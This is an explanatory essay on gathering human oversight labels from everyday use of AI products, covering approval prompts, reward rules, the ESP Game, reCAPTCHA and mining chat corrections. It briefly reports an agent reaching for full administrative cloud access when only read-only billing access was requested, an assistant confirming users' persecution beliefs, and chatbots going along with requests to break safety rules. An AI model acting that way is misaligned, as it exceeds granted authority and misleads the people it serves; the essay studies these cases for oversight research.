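# Collecting AI oversight labels through ordinary use of AI systems

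## What it means to collect oversight labels through ordinary use

AI developers depend on people to judge what their systems produce. Users make such judgments whenever they accept, correct or reject AI output in their own work. Collecting oversight labels through ordinary use means recording those judgments and using them to supervise the systems.

Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic, provides a small example. It is an AI agent, a system that takes actions over many steps, so it runs commands on the programmer's computer as well as writing code. In its manual mode, it first shows an approval prompt, where the user can allow or refuse the command. Suppose a programmer wants help with a failing test, the assistant proposes deleting a folder, and the programmer chooses "No". The command does not run. If the programmer's employer has turned on logging, the software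 also writes a record in a format that Anthropic documents. The record contains the tool, the decision "reject", and the source "user_reject", which means that a person chose No. Another setting adds the command itself, but the record has no field for the programmer's reason.

The company also collects similar data for itself. The readme file of Anthropic's *Claude Code* lists acceptances and rejections of code among the "feedback" it gathers, along with the conversation around them, and mentions policies against training models on that feedback. According to Anthropic's policy page, *Data usage*, whether data is used for training depends on the account. Anthropic trains new models on data from Free, Pro and Max accounts, including Claude Code sessions, if the model-improvement setting is on. It does not train generative models on commercial customers' code or prompts unless the customer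 opts in. An acceptance or rejection can therefore end up in an employer's audit log, in a training set, or in neither.

Even a recorded refusal can be an error. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged certain technical failures of the permission request as "user_reject", so older logs can contain refusals that nobody made.

### What developers do with a judgment

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of it. This teaches it to continue a passage, but not necessarily to give a correct or useful answer, so developers adjust the model afterwards. For years they did this mainly with human feedback. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines the common method. Developers collect people's preferences among outputs and train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict them. They then train the first model to produce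 outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers now also use synthetic data generated from written statements of how a model should behave, but Sharma and colleagues still describe human feedback as central.

The reward model makes a limited number of judgments go further, because it can score any number of outputs that no person has read. It also reproduces any flaws in those judgments.

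A developer with enough users can collect labels from their ordinary use of its product. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept, and Cursor uses that choice to compute the reward for training the model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains the training with a simplified rule in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. Training on this rule therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above one in four.

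Judgments can also serve as an evaluation score. Cursor compared versions of its coding agent, Composer, on live users without asking them to fill in a questionnaire. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more and that users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less. Human judgments can also be used to check automated graders. Sharma and colleagues had an AI model rate conversations for signs of harm and compared its ratings with human ones on a test set. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

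A judgment can also block an action, as the programmer's No did, though software increasingly does the blocking. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing the approval prompt with an automated check, by default on several of its plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The check blocks actions it classes as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Somebody still has to decide whether it blocks the right actions.

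### Human computation and the ways to obtain it

Researchers were working out how to gather small judgments from very large numbers of people well before chatbots existed. They called it human computation, which means having people carry out the steps of a computation that machines do badly. Quinn and Bederson's *Human Computation* (2011) traced the modern use of the term to Luis von Ahn's 2005 doctoral thesis and drew two conditions from the definitions then in use. The problem must be one that a computer might someday solve, and the system must direct what the people do. In their view, Wikipedia fails the second condition because its editors choose which articles to write.

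Machines have since become good at many things they used to do badly. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (Oppenlaender, Gadiraju and Hosio, 2025) reviewed the 250 papers that the field's main conference published from 2013 to 2024, and noted that generative AI can now do many of the tasks that researchers used to send to crowds. Since 2018, the conference had been shifting towards how people and AI systems make decisions together. Although reading a smudged word hardly needs a person any more, saying whether an AI system did what its user wanted often still does, because the user may be the only one who knows.

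*Human computation requires and enables a new approach to ethical review* (Vepřek, Seymour and Michelucci, 2020) lists four main ways of engaging people. Paid work is probably the easiest to recruit for. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, about 90% of tasks paid ten cents or less when Quinn and Bederson wrote. They warned that money also gives people a reason to cheat. Oppenlaender and colleagues raise a newer worry that paid workers pass their tasks to a language model, so the buyer doesn't get the human judgment they paid for.

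Volunteers need a cause they find interesting and important. When the computer scientist Jim Gray disappeared on a sailing trip in 2007, more than 12,000 people searched over 560,000 satellite images for his boat but did not find it. Games offer fun in place of a cause. Publishers have put small scientific tasks inside commercial games such as *EVE Online*, but it is hard to turn a chore into something people want to play.

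The last way is to give people access in exchange for doing a task. With reCAPTCHA, a visitor to a website typed a word from an old book to prove they were human, and the typing helped digitize the book. Quinn and Bederson called this "implicit work", a computation built into something people were already doing. They added that examples were scarce because it is very difficult to match a task to an existing activity.

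AI systems remove much of that difficulty. Someone who has asked for an answer has to decide whether to use it, and the decision is already a judgment of the output. A by-product label is such a judgment, recorded while a person does something else for their own reasons. The label from reCAPTCHA was also a by-product, but the smudged word had nothing to do with the email account that the visitor wanted to open. A programmer deciding about a command cares how the decision turns out. (A thumbs-up is a borderline case. The click serves little purpose except to leave a rating, but the person came for the answer, and the rating is an aside.)

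The developer gives up choosing which outputs get graded. It can pay reviewers to grade the hundred most worrying outputs, but users grade only what comes up in their daily use, and they apply their own standards.

Whether all of this counts as human computation is debatable. An approval prompt meets Quinn and Bederson's conditions, since the software puts a set question to the user. A log of which edits survived looks more like data mining, which they exclude. Their example is PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links between them. People made those links for their own reasons, in some cases before PageRank existed. *Crowdsourcing Systems on the World-Wide Web*, a survey from the same year, is broader and includes systems that "piggyback" on the traces people leave in another service. In practice, the classification matters less than the fact that a prompt at least fixes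 the question the user answered, while the developer has to guess what question a surviving edit answers.

### Preference labels and oversight labels

An oversight label is a human judgment of whether a system's output or action was correct, honest, safe or authorized, in a form that developers can use for training, evaluation or blocking. A preference label records that a person liked one output, or liked it more than another, whether or not it was correct. Most of the data from ordinary use is closer to preference labels, so schemes that collect oversight labels this way depend on whether that data can substitute for oversight judgments.

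User ratings sometimes agree with the labels a careful reviewer would give. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, for cases where the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, take over their moral judgments or script their personal decisions. In one group of cases, users sent partners, relatives and love interests messages that the assistant had drafted, and later regretted it. "It wasn't me" was a typical comment. Conversations that led to regretted actions received fewer thumbs-up than the baseline, and a careful reviewer would probably also have marked the scripting as a fault.

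The same research also found the opposite case, in which conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received thumbs-up at a rate above the baseline. In some of the worst of these conversations, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and the assistant answered with words like "CONFIRMED". A thumbs-up on such an answer accurately records the user's preference, but as an oversight label it marks a misleading answer as good. More data of the same sort would not help, because the answer misled the person rating it. Most users who went on to act on beliefs of this kind expressed continued belief and no regret.

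Severe cases of distorted belief were rare. An AI model identified them in 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations that the team sampled in December 2025. But the problem extends beyond the ratings. On synthetic prompts, Sharma and colleagues found that even a preference model trained explicitly for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes favored the response with more potential for distortion.

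How much the two labels differ seems to depend on the subject. Writing about Composer, Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. For code, that condition is often reasonable to assume, since broken code quickly annoys its owner. Sharma and colleagues found potential for distortion in under 1% of conversations about software, compared with roughly 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. But the labels can still differ for code. Under the simplified rule for Tab, an accepted suggestion with a security hole gets the same reward, 0.75, as a sound one.

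Users may have the most to offer on questions of authorization. In one incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The command might have worked, but it was wrong because nobody had granted that much power, and the person who made the request is well placed to say so. A refusal for that reason is an oversight label. The log would look the same if the programmer had refused because they wanted to go to lunch, which would not be an oversight label.

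### Too many outputs, and outputs too hard to judge

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a definition that fits each problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described the task as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight, which is mostly a problem of volume. Bowman and colleagues (2022) described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills, which is a problem of difficulty. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent can present both problems at once when it acts faster than a person can review and works outside the reviewer's expertise.

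Most research has addressed AI output that is difficult for humans to judge, for instance by having AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. It also reports no known literature on how human reviewers could keep up with large volumes of AI output, such as the programs and test runs that automated research produces.

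By-product labels help with volume. Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day. A paid reviewer who judged one every ten seconds for eight hours would get through 2,880, so reviewing them all would take about 139,000 people. The real number would be smaller because many requests show nothing on the screen, but it would still be too large for a review team. Users judge the outputs that do appear, and each new user brings both more outputs and another judge. As agents work alone for longer, users make fewer judgments relative to the amount of work done. Jackson and colleagues expect users of Composer to come back only every few hours, and their feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because it will concern a finished result rather than a single edit.

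Users may be able to judge AI work on difficult tasks because they see its consequences. A person who cannot read code can still notice that the program crashes, and may know things about their own business or body that no reviewer at an AI company does. Partial knowledge can also be useful. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) concerns tasks beyond any single expert, and shows how to estimate a system's performance from "complementary labels", which rule out an answer without identifying the right one. Users provide much the same kind of label when they reject an AI's answer.

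But those estimates depend on people who can reliably rule something out. Ordinary users can't react to a flaw that stays hidden for a year, or to a mistake in an argument that only a specialist could catch. If thousands of users miss the same problem for the same reason, their agreement adds no information. It is an open question whether by-product labels can help supervise this kind of work.

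## How the ESP Game and reCAPTCHA turned other tasks into labels

Luis von Ahn, whose thesis gave human computation its modern name, helped build two early systems that collected by-product labels on a large scale. In the ESP Game, launched in 2003, people labeled pictures while they played. In reCAPTCHA, launched in 2007, people transcribed old print during a website's security check. Both tasks were much simpler than judging whether an AI agent did its job properly. But the systems' designers published the rules, volumes and error rates, so we can work out what made the labels good.

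### The ESP Game

In 2003, search engines found pictures mainly by the text around them, which was often missing or misleading. For example, the first Google Images result for "car" was a map of Chicago. Describing pictures by hand was tedious, and paying people to do it was expensive. In *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, von Ahn and Dabbish proposed getting the descriptions from people playing a game for fun.

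The ESP Game pairs two strangers at random and shows them the same picture, with no way to communicate. Each types words until both have typed the same one, and then the pair scores points and moves on to the next picture. In one example, the first player types "purse", "bag" and "brown" while the second types "handbag" and then "purse", so "purse" becomes a label for the picture. A round has fifteen pictures and lasts two and a half minutes, with a large bonus for finishing all fifteen. A pair can skip a picture only if both players press the pass button. When nobody else is online, the game pairs a single player with a recording of someone's earlier guesses.

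Players of the ESP Game learn only that they must "think like each other", which is where the name comes from (ESP stands for extrasensory perception). The instructions include nothing about describing the picture, but a word about it is the easiest to agree on because the picture is the only thing the two strangers have in common.

With these rules alone, the game would collect "man" and "car" over and over. Von Ahn and Dabbish therefore made each agreed word "taboo" for its picture. After one pair agrees on "purse", the next pair to get that picture sees the word on the screen and cannot type it, its plural, or a phrase that contains it. They have to agree on another word, perhaps "leather" or "strap". The screen shows up to six taboo words. If pairs keep passing on a picture, the game retires it for some months.

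The labels were accurate. Von Ahn and Dabbish showed fifteen people who had never played the game twenty pictures, each with the first six words that pairs of players had agreed on. On average, these people said they would use 5.1 of the six words to describe the picture to someone who could not see it. They judged only 0.1 of the six to have nothing to do with the picture. The test was small, but searches for ten randomly chosen labels also returned only pictures that made sense for the label.

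### The projection and the audience

Von Ahn and Dabbish also estimated how fast the game could work. A pair produced 3.89 labels a minute on average. If 5,000 people played around the clock, that would be 2,500 pairs, and a day has 1,440 minutes:

2,500 × 3.89 × 1,440 ≈ 14.0 million labels a day

Google had indexed 425 million pictures at the time. At 14 million labels a day, each would have one label after 30.4 days, which the paper gives as 31. Getting 5,000 players seemed feasible, since Yahoo! Games alone had 107,000 people playing on a weekday afternoon.

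In its first four months, the game attracted 13,630 people, who produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures. More than 80% of them played on more than one day. Together they produced about 10,300 labels a day, which is less than two pairs would produce by playing continuously. The projection assumed 2,500 pairs playing continuously. At the actual rate, producing one label for each of Google's pictures would have taken about 113 years.

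*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) reports that the game had collected more than 50 million labels from at least 200,000 players by July 2008. The 5,000 players imagined in the projection would have produced that many in less than four days, but the real players took almost five years. The projection's labeling rate came from real play, so the weak part was its assumption about the audience. A game has to attract players who could be playing other games, and keep them. An AI product that already has millions of users doesn't have this problem, because they come for help with their own work.

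### Why players type the obvious word

A search engine gains little from having a person type an accurate label if a program can predict that label without seeing the picture. *Rethinking the ESP Game*, by Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic, describes a program that played the game without looking at the pictures. It guessed from statistics about which labels usually go together, using the taboo words on the screen as clues, and agreed with its human partner on 69% of all pictures and 81% of those with at least one taboo word.

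The data for this work came from Google Image Labeler, Google's version of the ESP Game, which ran from 2006 to 2011. According to Jain and Parkes, 81% of the pictures labeled "guy" in that data were also labeled "man", and more than a tenth of the taboo words were colors.

Jain and Parkes wanted to know whether the rules themselves produce this behavior. In their mathematical model, each picture has a fixed set of relevant words, some common in English and some rare. Each player first chooses how hard to think. With low effort, a player thinks only of the more common words, while with high effort any word in the set can come to mind, although common ones are still likelier. The player then decides what order to type the words in.

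Two players match once the same word has appeared on both their lists. If a player types "dog" first and the partner types it third, they match at the third position. In the model, players care only about matching early, because their time is limited and every word earns the same points. If the partner has an 80% chance of having thought of "dog" and a 10% chance of having thought of "canine", the player is better off typing "dog" first, and the partner reasons the same way.

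The result is a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better on average by changing alone. Jain and Parkes proved that low effort, with the most common words first, is such an equilibrium for any distribution of word frequencies except one in which all words are equally common. A player does better with low effort even against a partner who is thinking hard, provided that both type their most common words first. This is because rare words make an early match less likely. The proof doesn't assume that players are lazy, since thinking carries no penalty in the model.

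The obvious remedy is to award more points for rare words. Jain and Parkes analyzed a version in which players care only about which word they match on, and prefer rarer ones. Typing the rarest word first then becomes an equilibrium when both players have chosen the same effort level. This scoring may not make players think harder, though. High effort can be an equilibrium if word frequencies follow the usual pattern in English and the points rise suitably, for example by the same amount from each word to the next rarer one. But low effort is also an equilibrium, so two players could settle into typing the rarest of the easy words. The designer also has to know which words are relevant to the picture to set the points, which is what the game is supposed to find out. Jain and Parkes suggest awarding provisional points and correcting them after more people have played.

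Google varied the points according to how descriptive a word was, but Weber and colleagues thought the differences were too small. The taboo list, which was meant to add variety, also influences what players suggest. Bodoff and Vaknin (2013), in *Don't Look Here*, suspected that a player who reads "dog" on the list will think of "animal" sooner than of something unrelated elsewhere in the picture. Their experiment confirmed that players' suggestions lean towards the taboo words, which makes the collected labels less varied.

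Users of AI products are not trying to match a stranger, so they do not face this pressure. A developer could reintroduce it by rewarding users whose ratings agree with the majority. The safest choice would then be the rating a user expects others to give, and a user who noticed a subtle fault would have a reason not to report it.

### Other ways for players to check each other

Von Ahn and Dabbish later identified three templates for games in which two strangers verify each other's answers, and Jain and Parkes also list them. The ESP Game follows the output-agreement template, in which both players receive the same input and win by producing the same output.

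In an input-agreement game, players have to work out whether they have received the same input. In TagATune, the input is music. Each player hears a clip and types descriptions that the partner can read, and then both guess whether they are hearing the same piece. The software has the correct answer, so it can score their guesses. The descriptions are the labels, and a player who types misleading ones is likely to lose the round.

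In an inversion game, only one player sees the input, and that player has to help the other guess it. In Verbosity, one player sees a word such as "milk" and gives facts about it, such as that it is white or that people have it with cereal. If the partner guesses "milk", the facts were probably true and useful. Peekaboom uses the same template to locate objects in pictures.

Vague answers do worse in TagATune and Verbosity than in the ESP Game. "Music with drums" does not distinguish two rock songs, and "a thing in the kitchen" is too vague for anyone to guess "milk." Players do best by being informative, whereas in the ESP Game they do best by being predictable. But all of these games need a second person who is free to play. Someone who wants a contract summarized by noon will not stop to see whether a stranger can reconstruct the contract from the summary.

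### How reCAPTCHA read a word

reCAPTCHA needed no fun, because its users were already facing a test. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website shows to a visitor to find out whether the visitor is a person or a program. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, describes its premise as economic: the task should be cheap for a person and expensive for software, so that nobody can afford to open email accounts by the million. The usual puzzle was a row of distorted letters. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, in *reCAPTCHA*, estimated in 2008 that people typed more than 100 million of these a day, which added up to hundreds of thousands of hours, and nobody had any use for the answers.

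At the same time, large projects were scanning old books and newspapers and turning the pages into text with optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads printed letters. The software could not recognize about 20% of the words in older prints with faded ink and yellowed paper. People could read these words but programs could not, as a CAPTCHA requires.

A test needs a known answer, but nobody knew what the unreadable words were, so reCAPTCHA showed each one with a control word whose answer it already had. To find the unreadable words, the system had two different OCR programs read the page. It marked a word as suspicious if the programs disagreed about it or if it was not in an English dictionary. About 96% of the suspicious words had been misread by at least one program, and 99.74% of the rest had been read correctly by both. The system then distorted each suspicious word and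 its control word and showed them in random order. A visitor who typed the control word correctly passed the test, and the system recorded the other answer as a plausible reading.

This is an early example of a control item, a question with a known answer that tests the person answering. Both programs had failed to read the control words too, so visitors could not easily tell which word was the control and had to make an honest attempt at both words to get through.

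A single visitor could still make a typing mistake, so the system sent each suspicious word to several people and counted votes. Each person's answer counted as one vote and each program's reading as half a vote. A spelling needed at least 2.5 votes to be accepted. The paper's example is "morning", which OCR had not recognized, shown next to the control word "overlooks". The table shows how the voting on "morning" could go, using invented readings for the two programs and the visitors.

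| Reader | Control word typed correctly? | Reading | Votes for "morning" so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First OCR program | – | moming | 0 |
| Second OCR program | – | mornlng | 0 |
| First visitor | Yes | morning | 1 |
| Second visitor | No | morning | 1 |
| Third visitor | Yes | morning | 2 |
| Fourth visitor | Yes | morning | 3 |

The second visitor read "morning" correctly but mistyped the control word, so the answer did not count. The fourth visitor's answer took the total past 2.5 votes, and the system accepted "morning" as the correct reading. Since the first three valid answers agreed with each other and differed from both programs, "morning" could now serve as a control word for other visitors. The supply of control words therefore grew as people used the system. If one of the programs had read "morning" correctly, its half vote and two visitors' votes would have been enough. If a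 visitor had typed "mourning", the system would have shown the word to more people until one spelling had enough votes. The system discarded a word as unreadable if six people asked for a different pair before any spelling had enough votes.

Only two human answers were needed for 67.87% of the words. Two people's votes were not enough on their own, so at least one program must already have had the right reading. For these words, people were in effect choosing among the programs' readings, although they never saw them. Only about 4% of the words took six or more answers, including the words that nobody could read.

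### What it produced, and at what cost to users

To measure accuracy, von Ahn and colleagues took 50 articles from the *New York Times* archive, from five years between 1860 and 1970, and compared the system's text with transcriptions by two professionals. Out of 24,080 words, reCAPTCHA got 216 wrong, an accuracy of 99.1%. One of the OCR programs, on its own, got 3,976 wrong, an accuracy of 83.5%. The professional transcriptions had 189 errors of their own before the team corrected them. People typing isolated words to get into a website had nearly matched trained transcribers who could see the whole sentence. (The figure for reCAPTCHA includes an automatic cleanup of predictable human mistakes.)

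Misreading caused only a minority of the remaining errors. The most common cause was that the OCR programs had divided the page incorrectly, sometimes missing one or more words. More votes could not recover those words, because visitors never saw them. The same limit applies to an AI product. Its users can react only to what the software shows them, so if an agent leaves a step out of its report, they cannot reject that step.

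In reCAPTCHA's first year, people solved more than 1.2 billion puzzles and correctly deciphered over 440 million suspicious words, about 2.7 puzzles per word. That is equivalent to 17,600 books, assuming a book has 100,000 words and a quarter of them are suspicious. By the time of the paper, people were deciphering over four million words a day. Von Ahn and colleagues calculated that ordinary transcription at that rate, with two people typing every word, would need more than 1,500 full-time typists.

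On average, reCAPTCHA took visitors about as long as a conventional puzzle. In a test with 1,000 people in each group, a reCAPTCHA took 13.06 seconds and a conventional puzzle of seven random letters took 13.51, which is not a statistically significant difference. Two English words take about as long to type as seven random letters, but only for people who know English. Visitors from countries where English is not the native language took 16.32 seconds on reCAPTCHA and 13.91 on the conventional puzzle, so they spent a couple of extra seconds helping to digitize newspapers they might never read. They also failed reCAPTCHA more often, with success rates from 92.6% to 96.9% depending on the country, against at least 97.1% in English-speaking countries.

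Websites had their own reason to switch to reCAPTCHA. Programs could already solve some conventional CAPTCHAs more than 90% of the time, but the same programs failed on every reCAPTCHA. Words that two OCR programs had failed to read blocked programs better than letters that a computer had distorted. The archive needed people to transcribe these same words because software could not read them.

### After machines learned to read

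That arrangement could last only as long as people read scanned text better than software did. Von Ahn and colleagues pointed out that any program able to pass their test would be an advance in OCR. Archives could then use the program instead of relying on visitors.

Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009 and began adding photographs from Street View in 2012. Visitors had to read house numbers and, in later versions, pick out the squares of a picture that contained a crosswalk or a traffic light. The 2008 paper had suggested that a similar method might be used to tag images. Meanwhile, the text puzzles were becoming less useful for telling people from computers. The Next Web's *Meet Google's ambitious new CAPTCHA* (2014) reported that Google had found, about a year and a half earlier, that it could train computers to solve the traditional distorted text with 99.8% accuracy, while people had passed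 the 2008 version 96.1% of the time.

In response, Google stopped relying on the puzzle. *Are you a robot?* (2014) introduced a version in which many visitors only had to tick a box to say they were human. The software assessed visitors mainly by their behavior, such as how they interacted with the page, and showed a picture puzzle only to those it could not confidently classify. From 2017, another version ran its checks in the background, and low-risk visitors saw nothing. Google shut down the original text service in March 2018.

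Software now passes CAPTCHAs faster than people do, according to Rijo. In July 2026, Qué!'s *Adiós a los semáforos* (2026) ("Goodbye to the traffic lights") reported that Google was replacing picture puzzles with a QR code for visitors to scan, because AI had made the puzzles useless. *Google wants you to prove you're human* (McNeal, 2026) reported that Google was also testing a check in which visitors wave or make other gestures at their webcam. Visual and audio puzzles remain available for people who cannot do the gestures.

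Users who pass a security test by scanning a code or waving a hand do not transcribe words or label pictures. The tests continue, but the useful work that came with them has mostly gone. Google Image Labeler also changed when it returned in 2016, five years after the original closed. Volunteers no longer had a partner or had to think of words. Instead, they judged whether a picture's existing category was right, which is closer to checking a machine's work than to doing work that a machine cannot.

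### The conditions that made it work, applied to AI oversight

reCAPTCHA succeeded under five conditions. People needed to do the task anyway, it took seconds, it had one right answer, it was easy for people and hard for machines, and the system could check people with answers it already knew. The ESP Game met only some of them, and its weaknesses follow from the ones it missed. Nobody needed to play, so it had to compete for an audience. A picture has many right labels, so the game had to accept agreement in place of correctness, and players agreed on the obvious.

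Suppose an AI agent has rewritten the part of a company's software that calculates sales tax, and a programmer has to decide whether to keep the change. This is a fairly typical oversight judgment, since a mistake could cost the company money and may go unnoticed for months.

The programmer has to make a decision about the change anyway, and in this respect AI oversight does at least as well as reCAPTCHA. But unlike a reCAPTCHA visitor, who had no reason to prefer "morning" to "mourning", a programmer with a deadline has a reason to believe the change is fine, which can distort the label.

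Time is a bigger problem. A programmer can click "accept" in a second, but checking the tax rules properly could take an afternoon. reCAPTCHA could detect haste because a careless visitor was likely to get the control word wrong and had to try again, whereas a programmer who accepts carelessly can carry on working.

Some questions a developer might ask about an agent's work have one right answer, such as how much tax is due on a particular sale. Others depend on what the company wanted, such as whether the agent should also have reorganized the invoices, and another company could reasonably answer differently. Questions of this second kind are hard to settle by voting. reCAPTCHA could show the same word to strangers until enough of them agreed, but a stranger does not know what a programmer asked an agent to do, and may have no right to see the code. Most of these judgments will therefore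 be made only once, by one person.

Almost anyone who knew the language could easily read a faded word, and in 2008 software was clearly worse at it. An agent writing tax software may know both the programming language and the tax rules better than the programmer checking its work. The programmer has a narrower advantage, mostly in knowing what the company asked for. That advantage can also shrink, as people's advantage at reading distorted text did, once software gets access to the documents and conversations that explain what people want.

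Known answers are the hardest condition to reproduce. reCAPTCHA could show "overlooks" beside "morning" because it looked like any other difficult word, took the visitor only a few seconds, and did no harm if the visitor got it wrong. The equivalent for the tax code would be to put a change with a deliberate mistake among the real changes and see whether the programmer notices. If the programmer missed it, the mistake could end up in real invoices unless the software removed it in time, and even a harmless mistake would distract someone who is trying to finish a job. Sometimes a mistake that nobody planted is discovered later, when an automated test fails or a customer complains about a bill. A developer that had kept a record of the programmer accepting the change could then mark that acceptance as a mistake.

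## Choosing which user actions to count as labels

A programmer who accepts an agent's change to the sales-tax code usually does more than click "accept". They may also scroll through the change in a few seconds, rename a variable, tell the agent it rounded the tax the wrong way, and give the session a thumbs-up at the end. An AI developer could use any of these actions as a label for the quality of the agent's work, but the labels would not all agree.

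### The signals an AI product can record

The thumbs-up is explicit feedback, meaning a rating, reaction or vote that a user gives on purpose. Meta's Love reaction and a vote between two answers are other examples. The scrolling, the renamed variable and the complaint about rounding are implicit feedback, which a developer infers from behavior.

Explicit feedback is scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and earlier research suggesting that frequent requests for ratings make users less satisfied. People complain to a chatbot more readily than they rate it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) read a sample of longer chats for *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* and found that about a third contained a comment on the chatbot's previous answer.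 Most of these comments were corrections or requests for something missing.

| Signal | How often it occurs | Effort for the user | What it measures | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating or reaction | Rarely | One click | Satisfaction with the whole answer | Pleasing answers score well, and most users never rate |
| Side-by-side vote | Only when the product shows two answers | Reading both, then one click | Which answer the user prefers | Length, formatting and a confident tone win votes |
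| Accepting or rejecting a suggestion | At nearly every suggestion | One key or click | Whether the user is willing to use the output now | Hurried users accept plausible mistakes |
| Edit | When the user reuses the output | Seconds to hours, on the user's own work | Where the output differs from what the user wanted | Changes of taste look like repairs, and unread text survives |
| Correction in the next message | In about a third of longer chats | Writing a sentence | What the user found wrong or missing | Contented users seldom write |
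| Mouse or eye movement | Continuously, if the software tracks it | None | Where the user's attention went | Answer length, page layout and reading habits affect it |

Edits and corrections show which part of an output was wrong, whereas a rejected forty-line suggestion could have one bad line or forty. In a correction, the user may also say what they wanted instead. But corrections appear as ordinary text in the middle of a conversation, so the developer first has to find them.

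### Finding corrections in chat logs

Don-Yehiya and colleagues sorted users' comments into five categories. One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats, and dropped those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223 conversations, 77 contained a total of 101 cases of feedback. In the table's invented examples, a user has asked for a soup recipe for four people.

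| Category | Example | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | "I need a soup recipe that serves four." | 37 |
| Point out an error and correct it | "No, this serves two. Double it." | 18 |
| Point out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | "Is that enough for four?" | 24 |
| Positive feedback | "Great, thanks!" | 9 |

The first four categories count as negative. Praise is rare, probably because users gain nothing by giving it, whereas a correction may get them a better answer. The clarification category is the least certain, since the recipe may well be enough for four and the user may only want to be sure.

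Don-Yehiya and colleagues searched the whole collection by giving a language model the definitions and telling it to copy out each passage of feedback with its category. A script discarded any passage that did not appear in one of the user's messages. The search produced 173,859 examples from 115,312 conversations, with about fifteen negative examples for every positive one.

Many of those examples are doubtful. On the conversations the researcher labeled by hand, the model returned 134 passages, of which 58 were correct. It missed another 43 that it should have returned. Some of its mistakes are debatable. One user, after hearing how the chatbot worked, asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model classed this as a request for clarification, while the researcher considered it a new question.

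Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, set a harder test by labeling every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Two of them labeled some of the same conversations and agreed fairly consistently on whether a message contained feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The software did worse. With an improved prompt, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback.

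### The dispute over training on corrections

Liu and colleagues doubted that a developer could simply reward the answers users praised and penalize the ones they complained about. In the LMSYS-Chat-1M dataset, much of the praise was for answers in which the chatbot went along with requests to break its safety rules. Rewarding those answers would train the model to comply with harmful requests.

They therefore focused on complaints. For each answer that a user had complained about, a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote one replacement using only the user's original request and another also using the rejected answer and the complaint. The team trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations at a time from either LMSYS-Chat-1M or WildChat, a collection of chats about everyday tasks. If complaints are useful for training, the replacements that used them should produce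 better models.

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, models trained on replacements that used the complaint did better than models trained on replacements written from the request alone in three of the four combinations of model and chat collection. On WildBench, which has longer and more demanding questions from real users, they did worse in all four. Mistral-7B, trained on WildChat, scored 31.8 with replacements that used the complaint and 51.7 with replacements written from the request alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions already specify what the user wants, and that training a model to guess at unstated wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

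AI models graded the answers on both tests. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such graders hide the value of feedback. Their study tested whether a user's complaint about an answer helps a model repair that answer. It did not train any models.

In the first experiment, an AI model took good answers to 500 difficult questions and wrote four flawed versions of each, making 2,000 answers with one error apiece. For example, it could shorten a database command for deleting inactive users so that the command deleted every user. Two other models then revised each flawed answer, once with a simulated user complaint explaining the fix and once without. An AI judge that knew the fix checked whether the error was gone. The complaint raised the share of answers repaired from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, the larger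 model, and from 49.2% to 80.8% for Qwen3-8B.

The researchers then took 1,000 complaints from real conversations. They first had a model remove complaints that reflected only one user's wishes, such as saying that a pasta recipe should be vegan after asking only for a pasta recipe. The filter kept 47.9% of the feedback it examined. With the remaining complaints, the share of issues fixed rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

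Yet an AI judge that did not see the complaint usually preferred the revision written without it. For the large model on real conversations, the judge chose that revision 55% of the time and the one informed by the complaint 33% of the time, and the rest were ties. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at cases where only the informed revision had fixed the issue. The judge chose it in 34% of these cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. In the planted-error data, revisions written without feedback contained more stylistic changes and fewer changes of substance, so the judge appears to have rewarded stylistic polish.

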